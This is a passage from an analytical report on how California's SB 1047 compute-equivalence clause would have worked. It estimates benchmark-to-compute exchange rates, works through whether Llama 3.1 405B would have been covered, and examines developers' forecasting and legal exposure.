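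DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B. The intervals overlap, so V3 may not be the better model, but even a tie would mean that it matched Llama with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* describes this efficiency gain as an example of a long-running trend.

### Turning a score gap into compute

A gap of 4 or 14 points is hard to judge without knowing how much compute would close it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it for a technique such as fine-tuning:

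1. Measure the performance of a model trained efficiently with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the higher performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A technique with a gain of 5 improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute. Multiplying the model's actual compute by the gain gives its effective compute.

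Davidson's team took its numbers from published results, so it could often give only a minimum for the gain. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The resulting model, Toolformer, scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although OpenAI had used about 20 times as much compute to train GPT-3. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

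The gain from a single technique could vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tests. Averages over many tasks vary less.

On a capability index, step 3 requires an exchange rate between points and compute. Meta's model families give a rough one, because Meta trained the models within each family on similar amounts of text, which makes compute roughly proportional to size. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Epoch AI's score rises by 15 points for ten times the compute. From the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model it rises by 13.6 points for about 50 times the compute, or 8 points per tenfold increase. Taking 12 as a middle value:

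compute factor = 10^(gap in points / 12)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a 5-point gap is equivalent to a difference in compute of 10^(5/12), or about 2.6 times. At the Llama 3.1 rate it would be 4.2 times, and at the Llama 2 rate 2.2 times. So a regulator who counted models within 5 points of each other as "similar" would be ignoring a two- to fourfold difference in effective compute.

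The same rate can show how far apart the models in the first table might have been if their developers had used equal compute:

| Comparison | Actual gap | Gap at equal compute | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B | +4.2 | +17 | 25 |
| o1 over Llama 3.1 405B | +13.7 | +14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 over Grok 4 | +3.1 | +11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 over o1 | −3.0 | +9 | 6 |

These figures are rough, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. People also discuss these models partly because they differ so much, so a fair estimate of the spread needs a larger sample.

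### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they estimated training compute from parameters and tokens, and they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

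Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term measures improvements that all developers shared over time. The developer term measures how much better or worse a developer's models do than expected from their compute and date. The residual is the part of each model's y that the other terms don't explain.

With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The team measured how much each cause matters by adding the causes to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across the full sample and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Differences between developers explained another 14% to 18%, and shared progress explained little. The remaining variation, 47% in the full sample and 36% among major developers,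 was unexplained.

An equivalence clause with a date anchor fixes compute and the year, the two causes of variation that are easiest to predict. That leaves the developer and the residual, which accounted for at least half of the variation in both samples. Compute explained as much as it did only because it varied so widely. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

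The remaining differences are large. Relative to small developers, companies' compute efficiency ranged from 2.3 times as high for DeepSeek to about 60 times as high for Microsoft and Nvidia. Models from the same developer also varied. After adjusting for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If the middle of that range corresponds to a score of 50%, the equation gives the two models scores of about 65% and 35%. At 12 index points per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 41 would be worth 19 points, although the index and MMLU-Pro measure somewhat different things.

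The range is probably narrower for the models that legislators had in mind. Most of the sample came from a public leaderboard for downloadable models, where 770 entries derived from 211 base models. Many entries were therefore fine-tuned variants with the same compute figure, some made by people with little money or experience. Errors in the compute figures also add to the residual and make the models look more varied than they are.

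The company figures are even less reliable. The coefficients imply that DeepSeek was about half as compute-efficient as Meta in the full sample, but about seven times as efficient as Meta among the larger models of major developers. OpenAI's figure is too imprecise to show whether the company was more or less efficient than a small developer. These figures are too unreliable for deciding whose skill a hypothetical reference model should reflect, but they are good evidence that the choice matters.

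Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Models trained with equal compute could still differ widely, because this finding is about the scores of the best models. They estimate that compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which is enough to outweigh most differences in skill.

The date matters too. Over about a year and a half, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 a year. Other estimates are mostly higher:

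- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the figure for the Llama family at 5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. Its calculation leaves out distilled models.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how one averages. It tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each capability level, which includes gains from post-training and from copying stronger models.
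- Epoch AI's review of the evidence settles on a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

A critic of the MIRI estimate argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the result, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the post's author reran the analysis without them. The higher figure fell to 44 times a year and the lower stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic's stronger objection was that results for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is fragile.

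Parker Whitfill, another critic, pointed out that such estimates often assume all laboratories have equally good methods at a given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. The spread between developers therefore makes the trend over time harder to measure, and placing a reference model "in 2024" requires knowing both the spread and the trend. If the rate of progress were 10 times a year, using methods from the end of 2024 instead of the start would add 12 index points.

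### Data, design and size

Much of the difference probably comes from training data. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages. Later ones select, clean and rewrite their text, and increasingly use other models to generate it. Davidson's team estimated that fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text had a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests, and more than 67 on mathematics tests. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, which relied heavily on synthetic text, scores 131.0 on the Epoch index, two points above Llama 3.1 405B.

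Some of that advantage may come from tuning models to tests, which *Epoch AI* warns that developers of downloadable models seem to do more aggressively. Microsoft's very high compute factor in the Mertens study may be partly due to such tuning.

Architecture, the way a model's parameters are arranged, is harder to assess because its effect can depend on scale. Gundlach and Fogelson (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The results imply total gains of more than 20,000 times when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10^18.

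Gundlach and Fogelson found that the benefit of many smaller improvements changed little with scale. Most developers in 2024 used some form of transformer, so their designs differed from each other much less than a transformer differs from an LSTM. But a design whose advantage grows with scale could make almost no difference in small test runs and a large one at 10^26 FLOP, and a forecaster relying on those runs would miss it.

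One important design choice is how many of its parameters a model uses for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its 671 billion and so needs less compute than a conventional model of that size.

A model's performance also depends on how its developer divides compute between parameters and training text. In Epoch AI's presentation of their accounting, Gundlach and Fogelson attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gain to the switch to transformers and the better balance of text and parameters that came with the Chinchilla work. Developers knew about this balance by 2024, so the remaining differences mostly came from deliberate choices to train smaller, cheaper models.

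### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can make a model look extremely efficient because its listed compute leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Mertens and colleagues used to show how little compute a modest score had come to require, has a listed compute of only 10^21.4 FLOP. For a model of its size, that is enough to train on about 100 billion tokens, far less text than developers normally use. Nvidia needed so little because it made the model by shrinking a larger one and retraining what was left.

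How much ability survives depends on the size of the new model and on the test. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
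| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of it on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On GPQA it scores not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. Judged on MATH alone, it would seem much closer to R1 than it is.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) say in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that reusing an existing model could reduce it by a factor of up to about ten. Both figures are larger than the factor of 2.6 that a 5-point margin represents.

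### Reasoning training and time to think

The largest jump in 2024 came from reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest MATH problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference.

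Reasoning training is only one of several causes of the 29-point rise on GPQA from GPT-4o to o1. At its highest setting, o1 also uses far more computation to answer each question. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain whether o1 started from GPT-4o or how much extra compute its training took. OpenAI released the models seven months apart and may have improved the data and other parts of post-training between releases. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg) acknowledges similar doubts about which models can be fairly compared and calls its estimates highly uncertain. It attributes only about half of the benefit to the training itself.

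DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence for the effect of training, because its developer published more details. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI estimates that this training used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training, which is modest for such a large gain but not negligible. The model also learned to write longer answers during training, so even here some of the improvement comes from extra compute at test time.

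Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that post-training would let models overtake others with far more pre-training. They noted that some techniques work better on larger models, which would help preserve the ranking by pre-training compute. They also suggested that regulators could allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future post-training improvements.

On the Epoch index, o1 scores 13.6 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, equivalent to about 14 times the compute. A single change in post-training had used up the whole buffer within months. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, scores 18 points above GPT-4o, equivalent to about 30 times the compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after o1, scores 5 points below o1 even though it was probably trained with several times the compute. GPT-5 scores 12 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*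 notes that GPT-5 also took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Heim and Koessler were therefore wrong about the overall ranking, at least for a while, but less wrong about the size of the gains. They had doubted that post-training could match "orders of magnitude more compute", and a factor of 14 or 30 is only about 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training, so its low score doesn't show that pre-training no longer mattered. If every developer used the same post-training, the models with more pre-training might still score higher. Lawmakers can't assume the same post-training, because in December 2024 a competent developer could have produced either kind of model.

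Computation at test time widens the range further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual computation can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports that o3 does significantly better with tools than without them. Neither extra computation nor tools change the model's training compute, so the spread at 10^26 FLOP depends partly on how much of each the tester allows.

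### The compute figures are uncertain too

The training compute of closed models is usually estimated by outsiders. Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates for 16 models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP. A commenter on the MIRI post estimates about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times lower. At 12 index points per tenfold increase in compute, that difference corresponds to almost 16 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

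The choice of figure also affects the study's best-known result. Added compute more than accounts for the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 if the higher figure is used, but accounts for about three-quarters of it with the lower figure and the same coefficient. When the team repeated its analysis without the website's estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier, so the general conclusion seems reliable even though the exact share doesn't.

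A developer knows which operations it ran but still has to decide which ones to count in the total. In the cases Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, fine-tuning added at most 14% to pre-training compute, except for one small robotics model where it added 200%. Reasoning training has since made post-training use much more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that growth would slow to about four times a year once that happened. If reasoning training takes as much compute as pre-training, counting it doubles the total.

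Synthetic data also makes it unclear how much compute a model was trained with. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of Phi-4's training text, and Epoch AI estimates that this took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. European law counts such compute, but Biden's executive order did not, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own estimates. Developers also use models to filter data, build practice tasks and grade answers during reinforcement learning, and current rules give little guidance on most of this work.

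Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate training text. The total is 8.5, 9.5 or 11.5 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on which of these count, and only the last is above the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047's equivalence clause was also unclear about which compute counted for the reference model. This matters because a reference model with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training alone would normally be stronger than one whose 10^26 FLOP also had to cover reinforcement learning and generating training text.

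## What happens when the comparison is tried on a real model?

Suppose Meta had asked at the end of 2024 whether the spring version of SB 1047's equivalence clause covered Llama 3.1 405B. The model is a good test case because Meta published its training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a little over a third of the threshold. The calculation below is an illustration made for this reference. It assumes the clause refers to the finished model's performance, and it uses index scores from September 2026, which nobody had in 2024.

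### Choosing the models

The hypothetical reference model's score has to be estimated from other models' scores and compute. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the sample is models released in 2024, excluding reasoning models for now.

A model also needs a compute estimate that doesn't depend on its test scores. Epoch AI estimated compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several other closed models by working backward from benchmark results. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such estimates here would also be circular, because a model whose compute was inferred from its scores will fall near a line relating compute to scores.

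Eleven models remain after excluding Llama 3.1 405B so that it can't influence the standard it is compared against. Epoch AI gives compute figures for most of them. Nearly all are downloadable, because developers of closed models rarely publish enough information to estimate compute.

| Model | Released in 2024 | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June | 4.3 × 10^23 | 119.5 | −0.5 |
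| Llama 3 8B | April | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June | 2.1 × 10^24 | 122.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | June | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.1 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | April | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122.6 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.5 | −0.8 |
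| Mistral Large | February | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121.0 | −6.0 |
| Grok-2 | December | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.8 | +1.6 |

The figure for Mistral Large is the least reliable. It comes from a report that the company spent about €20 million on training, combined with a guess at the rental price of the chips.

### The line and its interval

The straight line that best fits these models is:

predicted ECI = 2.43 + 4.975 × log₁₀(compute)

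At 10^26 FLOP, log₁₀(compute) is 26, so the prediction is:

2.43 + 4.975 × 26 ≈ 131.8

The slope of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute is well below the 12 points used earlier to convert score gaps into compute. The 12-point rate came from comparing models by one developer. This sample mixes developers, and its highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3, used only a moderate amount of compute, so its high score doesn't steepen the line. A slope of 12 through the middle of the same data would put Llama 3.1 405B at 137, 8 points above its real score. The fitted line puts it at 129.7, less than a point too high.

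The last column of the table shows how far each model is from the line. Squaring those distances and adding them gives 170.5. Dividing by 9 (the 11 models minus the two numbers estimated for the line) and taking the square root gives the typical distance:

√(170.5 / 9) ≈ 4.35 points

Compute explains only 31% of the variation in these scores, close to the 32% that Mertens and colleagues found in their much larger sample.

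For the 95% prediction interval, the multiplier for a sample this small is 2.262. The average log compute of the 11 models is 24.55, and the squared distances from that average add up to 3.14:

131.8 ± 2.262 × 4.35 × √(1 + 1/11 + (26 − 24.55)²/3.14) ≈ 131.8 ± 13.1

A single model trained with 10^26 FLOP should therefore score between 118.7 and 144.9. The interval for the average score of such models is narrower (±8.6 points) but still runs from 123.2 to 140.4.

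Adding the circular data for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro barely changes the prediction, to 131.2, but shrinks the interval for a single model to ±8.7. Much of that added precision is false, because the five compute figures came from the models' own scores.

### The verdict on Llama

Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0. If the clause refers to the expected score of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the bar can be the predicted score of 131.8. A fitted line doesn't give a true minimum or maximum, so the ends of the prediction interval serve as estimates for a weak and a strong training run. The margins of 2 and 5 points are two possible meanings of "similar".

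| Reading | Bar | Llama's gap | Covered with a 2-point margin? | Covered with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 118.7 | +10.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value | 131.8 | −2.8 | No | Yes |
| Maximum | 144.9 | −15.9 | No | No |

A lower minimum or a higher maximum wouldn't change the verdicts in those two rows. The expected-value reading is the most sensible of the three, and its verdict depends entirely on the margin.

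It also depends on Llama's own score, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8. Llama would be covered under both margins at the top of that range, where it would be within a point of the bar, and under neither at the bottom, where it would be 7 points short.

DeepSeek-V3 is an easier case. If we remove it from the sample and refit the line, the bar is 131.0, below the model's score of 133.1. The expected-value reading would therefore have covered a model trained with a thirtieth of the threshold compute. The clause was meant to catch such models, though DeepSeek would have had trouble predicting before training that its model would score above the bar.

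### Checking the forecast against Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

No known public model from 2024 can be used to test the prediction directly, because the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Kumar and Manning counted two such models by April 2025, but the list depends on whose estimates one uses.

Grok 3's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is fairly solid, since it rests on the training time and the hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, is much less certain. One of Epoch AI's estimates is only 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but that is another figure inferred from benchmark scores. For a separate estimate of training costs, Epoch AI put the run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the low end comes to:

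40,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The high end is 5.6 × 10^26. A figure near the middle, 2.5 × 10^26, also matches tmychow's assumption in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4.

| Model | Compute | Predicted ECI | 95% prediction interval | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 135.1 | 119.5 to 150.7 | 139.1 |
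| GPT-4.5 | about 2.5 × 10^26 | 133.8 | 119.2 to 148.3 | 137.6 |

Both models beat the forecast by about 4 points. This puts them well inside their intervals, but the intervals are about 30 points wide, so a score outside them would be unlikely. GPT-4.5's result also depends on the estimate of its compute. It beats the forecast by 7 points if the estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, but falls 2 points short with the much higher figure that Mertens and colleagues used, about 4 × 10^27.

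The earlier check by tmychow gave a similar result with a different sample. GPT-4.5 was on or above a trend fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models alone.

If we follow the slope of the line back from each model to 10^26 FLOP, we get a bar of 135.8 from Grok 3 and 135.7 from GPT-4.5. Llama would then miss the bar by almost 7 points and fall outside both margins. But Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are imperfect stand-ins for a 2024 model, because their developers released them about eight months after the average model in the sample and could have used newer methods. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, or about 4 points over eight months, which is as much as the whole error. Adjusting by the full 4 points would probably be too much, since part of the yearly gain came from using more compute.

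There are also only two runs, both by companies with unusually large budgets. The index uses each model's highest score across settings, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so it doesn't hold elicitation constant.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the next table repeats the calculation under the expected-value reading with one main choice changed. The last three rows use margins of 2 and 5 percentage points. Gaps are calculated from unrounded values.

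| Change | Models in fit | Bar | Llama's score | Gap | Covered: 2 points / 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 131.8 | 129.0 | −2.8 | No / Yes |
| Add three models from 2023 | 14 | 131.1 | 129.0 | −2.2 | No / Yes |
| Use only Meta's smaller models | 3 | 132.2 | 129.0 | −3.2 | No / Yes |
| Leave out DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 131.0 | 129.0 | −2.1 | No / Yes |
| Use methods from January to June | 7 | 130.0 | 129.0 | −1.1 | Yes / Yes |
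| Use methods from July to December | 4 | 134.8 | 129.0 | −5.9 | No / No |
| Add the reasoning model o1 | 12 | 136.9 | 129.0 | −8.0 | No / No |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 44% | 51% | +7 | Yes / Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME, straight line | 8 | 13.5% | 10% | −3.5 | No / Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME, S-curve | 8 | 25% | 10% | −15 | No / No |

The first three changes don't alter the verdict. The models added from 2023 are Llama 2 70B, Yi-34B and GPT-4. The line fitted to Meta's three smaller models predicts 129.1 for Llama 3.1 405B, surprisingly close to the actual 129.0. With only three models at two levels of compute, some of that accuracy must be luck, but it fits the earlier evidence that developers' forecasts are best for their own recipes.

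The date matters more. Four models are too few to fit a slope, so the two half-year rows keep the original slope and shift the line to pass through each group's average. Llama is covered under both margins with the methods of early 2024, but under neither with those of late 2024. SB 1047 did not specify a day within the year, so whether Llama is covered depends on which half of the year is used.

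Changing the edition of the index can also flip the result. Epoch AI published an earlier edition that covers models up to December 2025. It has no separate score for the original DeepSeek-V3, so the fair comparison is with the row that leaves that model out. With the same ten models, Llama is 1.9 points below the bar on the older scores instead of 2.1, so a 2-point margin would cover it only on the older scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced another change in *Our latest work*, to a Bayesian method of calculating the index. A law that relied on an index would need to specify which edition to use.

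Switching to a single benchmark seems to have an even larger effect, but part of it comes from the change in sample. GPQA Diamond scores were available for only eight of the 11 models, and the three missing ones (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Grok-2) have the highest index scores. Refitting the index to the same eight models gives a bar of 126.7, which Llama also clears, so the change in sample alone would have changed the verdict.

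The slope on GPQA Diamond is another weak point. The eight models gain about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, while Epoch AI found a gain of about 12 in a wider set of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Using Epoch AI's slope with the same eight models raises the bar to 56%, which puts Llama 5 points short. Many models below 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they didn't follow the required answer format. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, where random guessing gets 25%. Including many such models could distort the fitted line for reasons that have little to do with scientific ability.

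Scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, are low, unlike those on a saturated test. None of the eight models with scores in Epoch AI's data got more than 16%, and three got about 1%. A straight line and an S-curve are both possible fits, but the line gives a bar of 13.5% and the S-curve gives one of 25%. The S-curve's 95% prediction interval rules out very little, since it runs from 2% to 85%.

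Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 show which curve was better:

| Model | Straight line | S-curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17% | 47% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 16% | 38% | 38% |

The exact match for GPT-4.5 depends on an uncertain compute figure. With 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the S-curve would have predicted 20%. The straight line was still badly wrong for both models, but a careful forecaster would have avoided it, since scores this close to zero can't keep falling in a straight line. The sample matters here too. On the index, the same eight models give a bar of 134.6, so Llama falls 5.6 points short and is not covered under either margin.

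Reasoning has the largest effect on the index. OpenAI's o1 is the only 2024 reasoning model with even a rough compute estimate (about 4 × 10^25 FLOP), and adding it raises the bar by 5 points. An independent estimate gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. On the original line, a tenfold increase in compute adds 5.0 points, which would put a reasoning model trained with 10^26 FLOP at 136.8.

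xAI's Grok 4, a reasoning model from July 2025, provides one more check. It scored 146.9 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The original line predicts 135.3 for that much compute, almost 12 points too low, while the line that includes o1 predicts 142.5.

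## Could a developer know whether it was covered?

Llama 3.1 405B was easy to assess because Meta had finished it and published its compute. But SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several duties before they began training a covered model, so a developer would have had to decide whether the equivalence clause applied while its own model was still only a plan.

The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a covered model as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of compute. Under a literal reading, no model was covered until its training ended, so the duties that came before training could never have applied. A court would presumably have read the definition to include planned models.

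### Before and after training

A compute threshold is easy to apply in advance, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that capabilities are harder to predict. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. It concludes that definitions based on capabilities are difficult to use for regulating development, though they can work for rules that apply before release.

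Under an equivalence clause, even finishing the model may not help much, because only one of the two scores becomes measurable. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they combine like this:

uncertainty in the gap = √(uncertainty in own score² + uncertainty in reference score²)

In the Llama calculation, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP had an expected score of 131.8, with a 95% range of ±8.6. Suppose a developer forecasts that its own model will score 129.0, give or take 6 points, and the finished model also scores 129.0, with a measurement error of 3 points. The last two columns show the chance that the model is no more than 2 or 5 points behind the reference, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

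| Stage | Own score | Gap | Within 2 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 129.0 ± 6 | −2.8 ± 10.5 | 44% | 66% |
| After training | 129.0 ± 3 | −2.8 ± 9.1 | 43% | 68% |

After spending tens of millions of dollars on training, the developer would still not know whether the law applied, mostly because the reference model would still be hypothetical.

A surprising result would be more informative. If the finished model scored 137, the chance that it met the bar would be 94% with the smaller margin and 99% with the larger one. But by then it would be too late for the developer to do what the bill required before training.

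### What counts as a reasonable expectation

The words "could reasonably be expected" give that developer some protection. If nobody could reasonably have predicted such a high score, the model arguably never met the definition, however strong it turned out to be. The developer would have needed a sensible forecast, even if it proved wrong.

The word "could" makes the clause broader, though, which is worse for the developer. "Would reasonably be expected" would have referred to the most likely result, but "could" suggests that the clause applies if reference-level performance is one of several results a sensible forecaster might expect. In the example above, one competent expert might predict that the model would match the reference and another that it would fall short. Under this reading, the clause covers the model. It also covers more models when forecasts are less certain, which is odd.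 But it gives cautious developers a usable rule, which is to assume the law applies whenever experts could reasonably disagree.

The clause also doesn't specify whose expectation matters. It could be the developer's own, that of a typical competent developer, or that of an outsider with public information. A leading laboratory can use results from its own small training runs to forecast its model's performance much better than an outsider can. In negligence cases, US courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have done, but they also consider any special knowledge the defendant had. A court that followed this approach wouldn't let a laboratory ignore its internal forecasts in favor of a crude public curve.

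The bill answered a similar question for the limited duty exemption. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" risk or weakness in its testing. The problem counted as reasonably foreseeable if certain public bodies, or another developer of a comparable model, had identified it by the time of release, even if the other developer hadn't published its findings. If a court used this definition for coverage, it could hold a company responsible for not knowing a competitor's private results, including results from after training began. That would be unfair, and the bill applies the definition only to exemptions.

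In June, California legislators replaced the equivalence clause with a cost test. Their June 5 text refers to the cost of compute "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This settled whose judgment counted, and the same words would have improved the equivalence clause.

Whoever's judgment counts, a developer would want evidence from before training to defend its decision. The most useful records would be:

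- The planned compute, model size and training data, with the small runs behind the forecast.
- The models, benchmarks and formula used to estimate the reference score.
- A range for each forecast, along with any internal forecasts that disagreed.
- The results during training that would make the developer reconsider.

The bill didn't require any of this. A developer that decided it wasn't covered had nothing to file, so the attorney general might never have learned that the decision was close. The developer's own employees might have told the attorney general, since the bill protected those who reported suspected violations. An internal forecast that put the model above the bar would have been awkward evidence against a company that relied on a lower forecast.

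### What a mistake would have cost

Under the April text, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. At the prices in Clark's estimate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $40 million. If that compute were the only cost counted, the maximum fines would be about $4 million and $12 million. The text didn't specify whether breaching several duties for one model counted as one violation or several.

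The attorney general could seek a fine without showing that anyone had been harmed. A court could also award damages or order a full shutdown of the model. It could order the developer to delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The bill excused some honest mistakes if the developer reported them promptly, but only errors "regarding a limited duty exemption". The text gave no such relief to a developer that had wrongly concluded that its model wasn't covered. The California Legislature's April 8 version had the same limit, under the exemption's earlier name, and the Senate Judiciary Committee described the relief the same way.

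The good-faith provision treated two similar mistakes differently. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, and both honestly underestimate them. One accepts that its model is covered and claims an exemption. The other believes its model falls just short of being covered and does nothing. Only the first could use the provision, although the second had to make the harder forecast.

A developer whose model was near the threshold for coverage could have protected itself by treating the model as covered and claiming an exemption. But it would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and a model close to the reference was unlikely to qualify by comparison with a weaker model. Without an exemption, the developer would have had to carry out all the duties to be sure of complying.

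The developer that did nothing could still have argued that its forecast was reasonable and that the definition therefore didn't apply. The April 16 amendments also gave the attorney general discretion over whether to sue, replacing "shall commence" with "may bring". A heavy fine for an honest forecasting error seems unlikely, but the developer would have been relying on the attorney general's restraint.

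The June text barred civil penalties for violations before 2026. Legislators had already removed the equivalence clause, so this grace period came with the version that was much easier to apply.

### When a customer has rented enough compute

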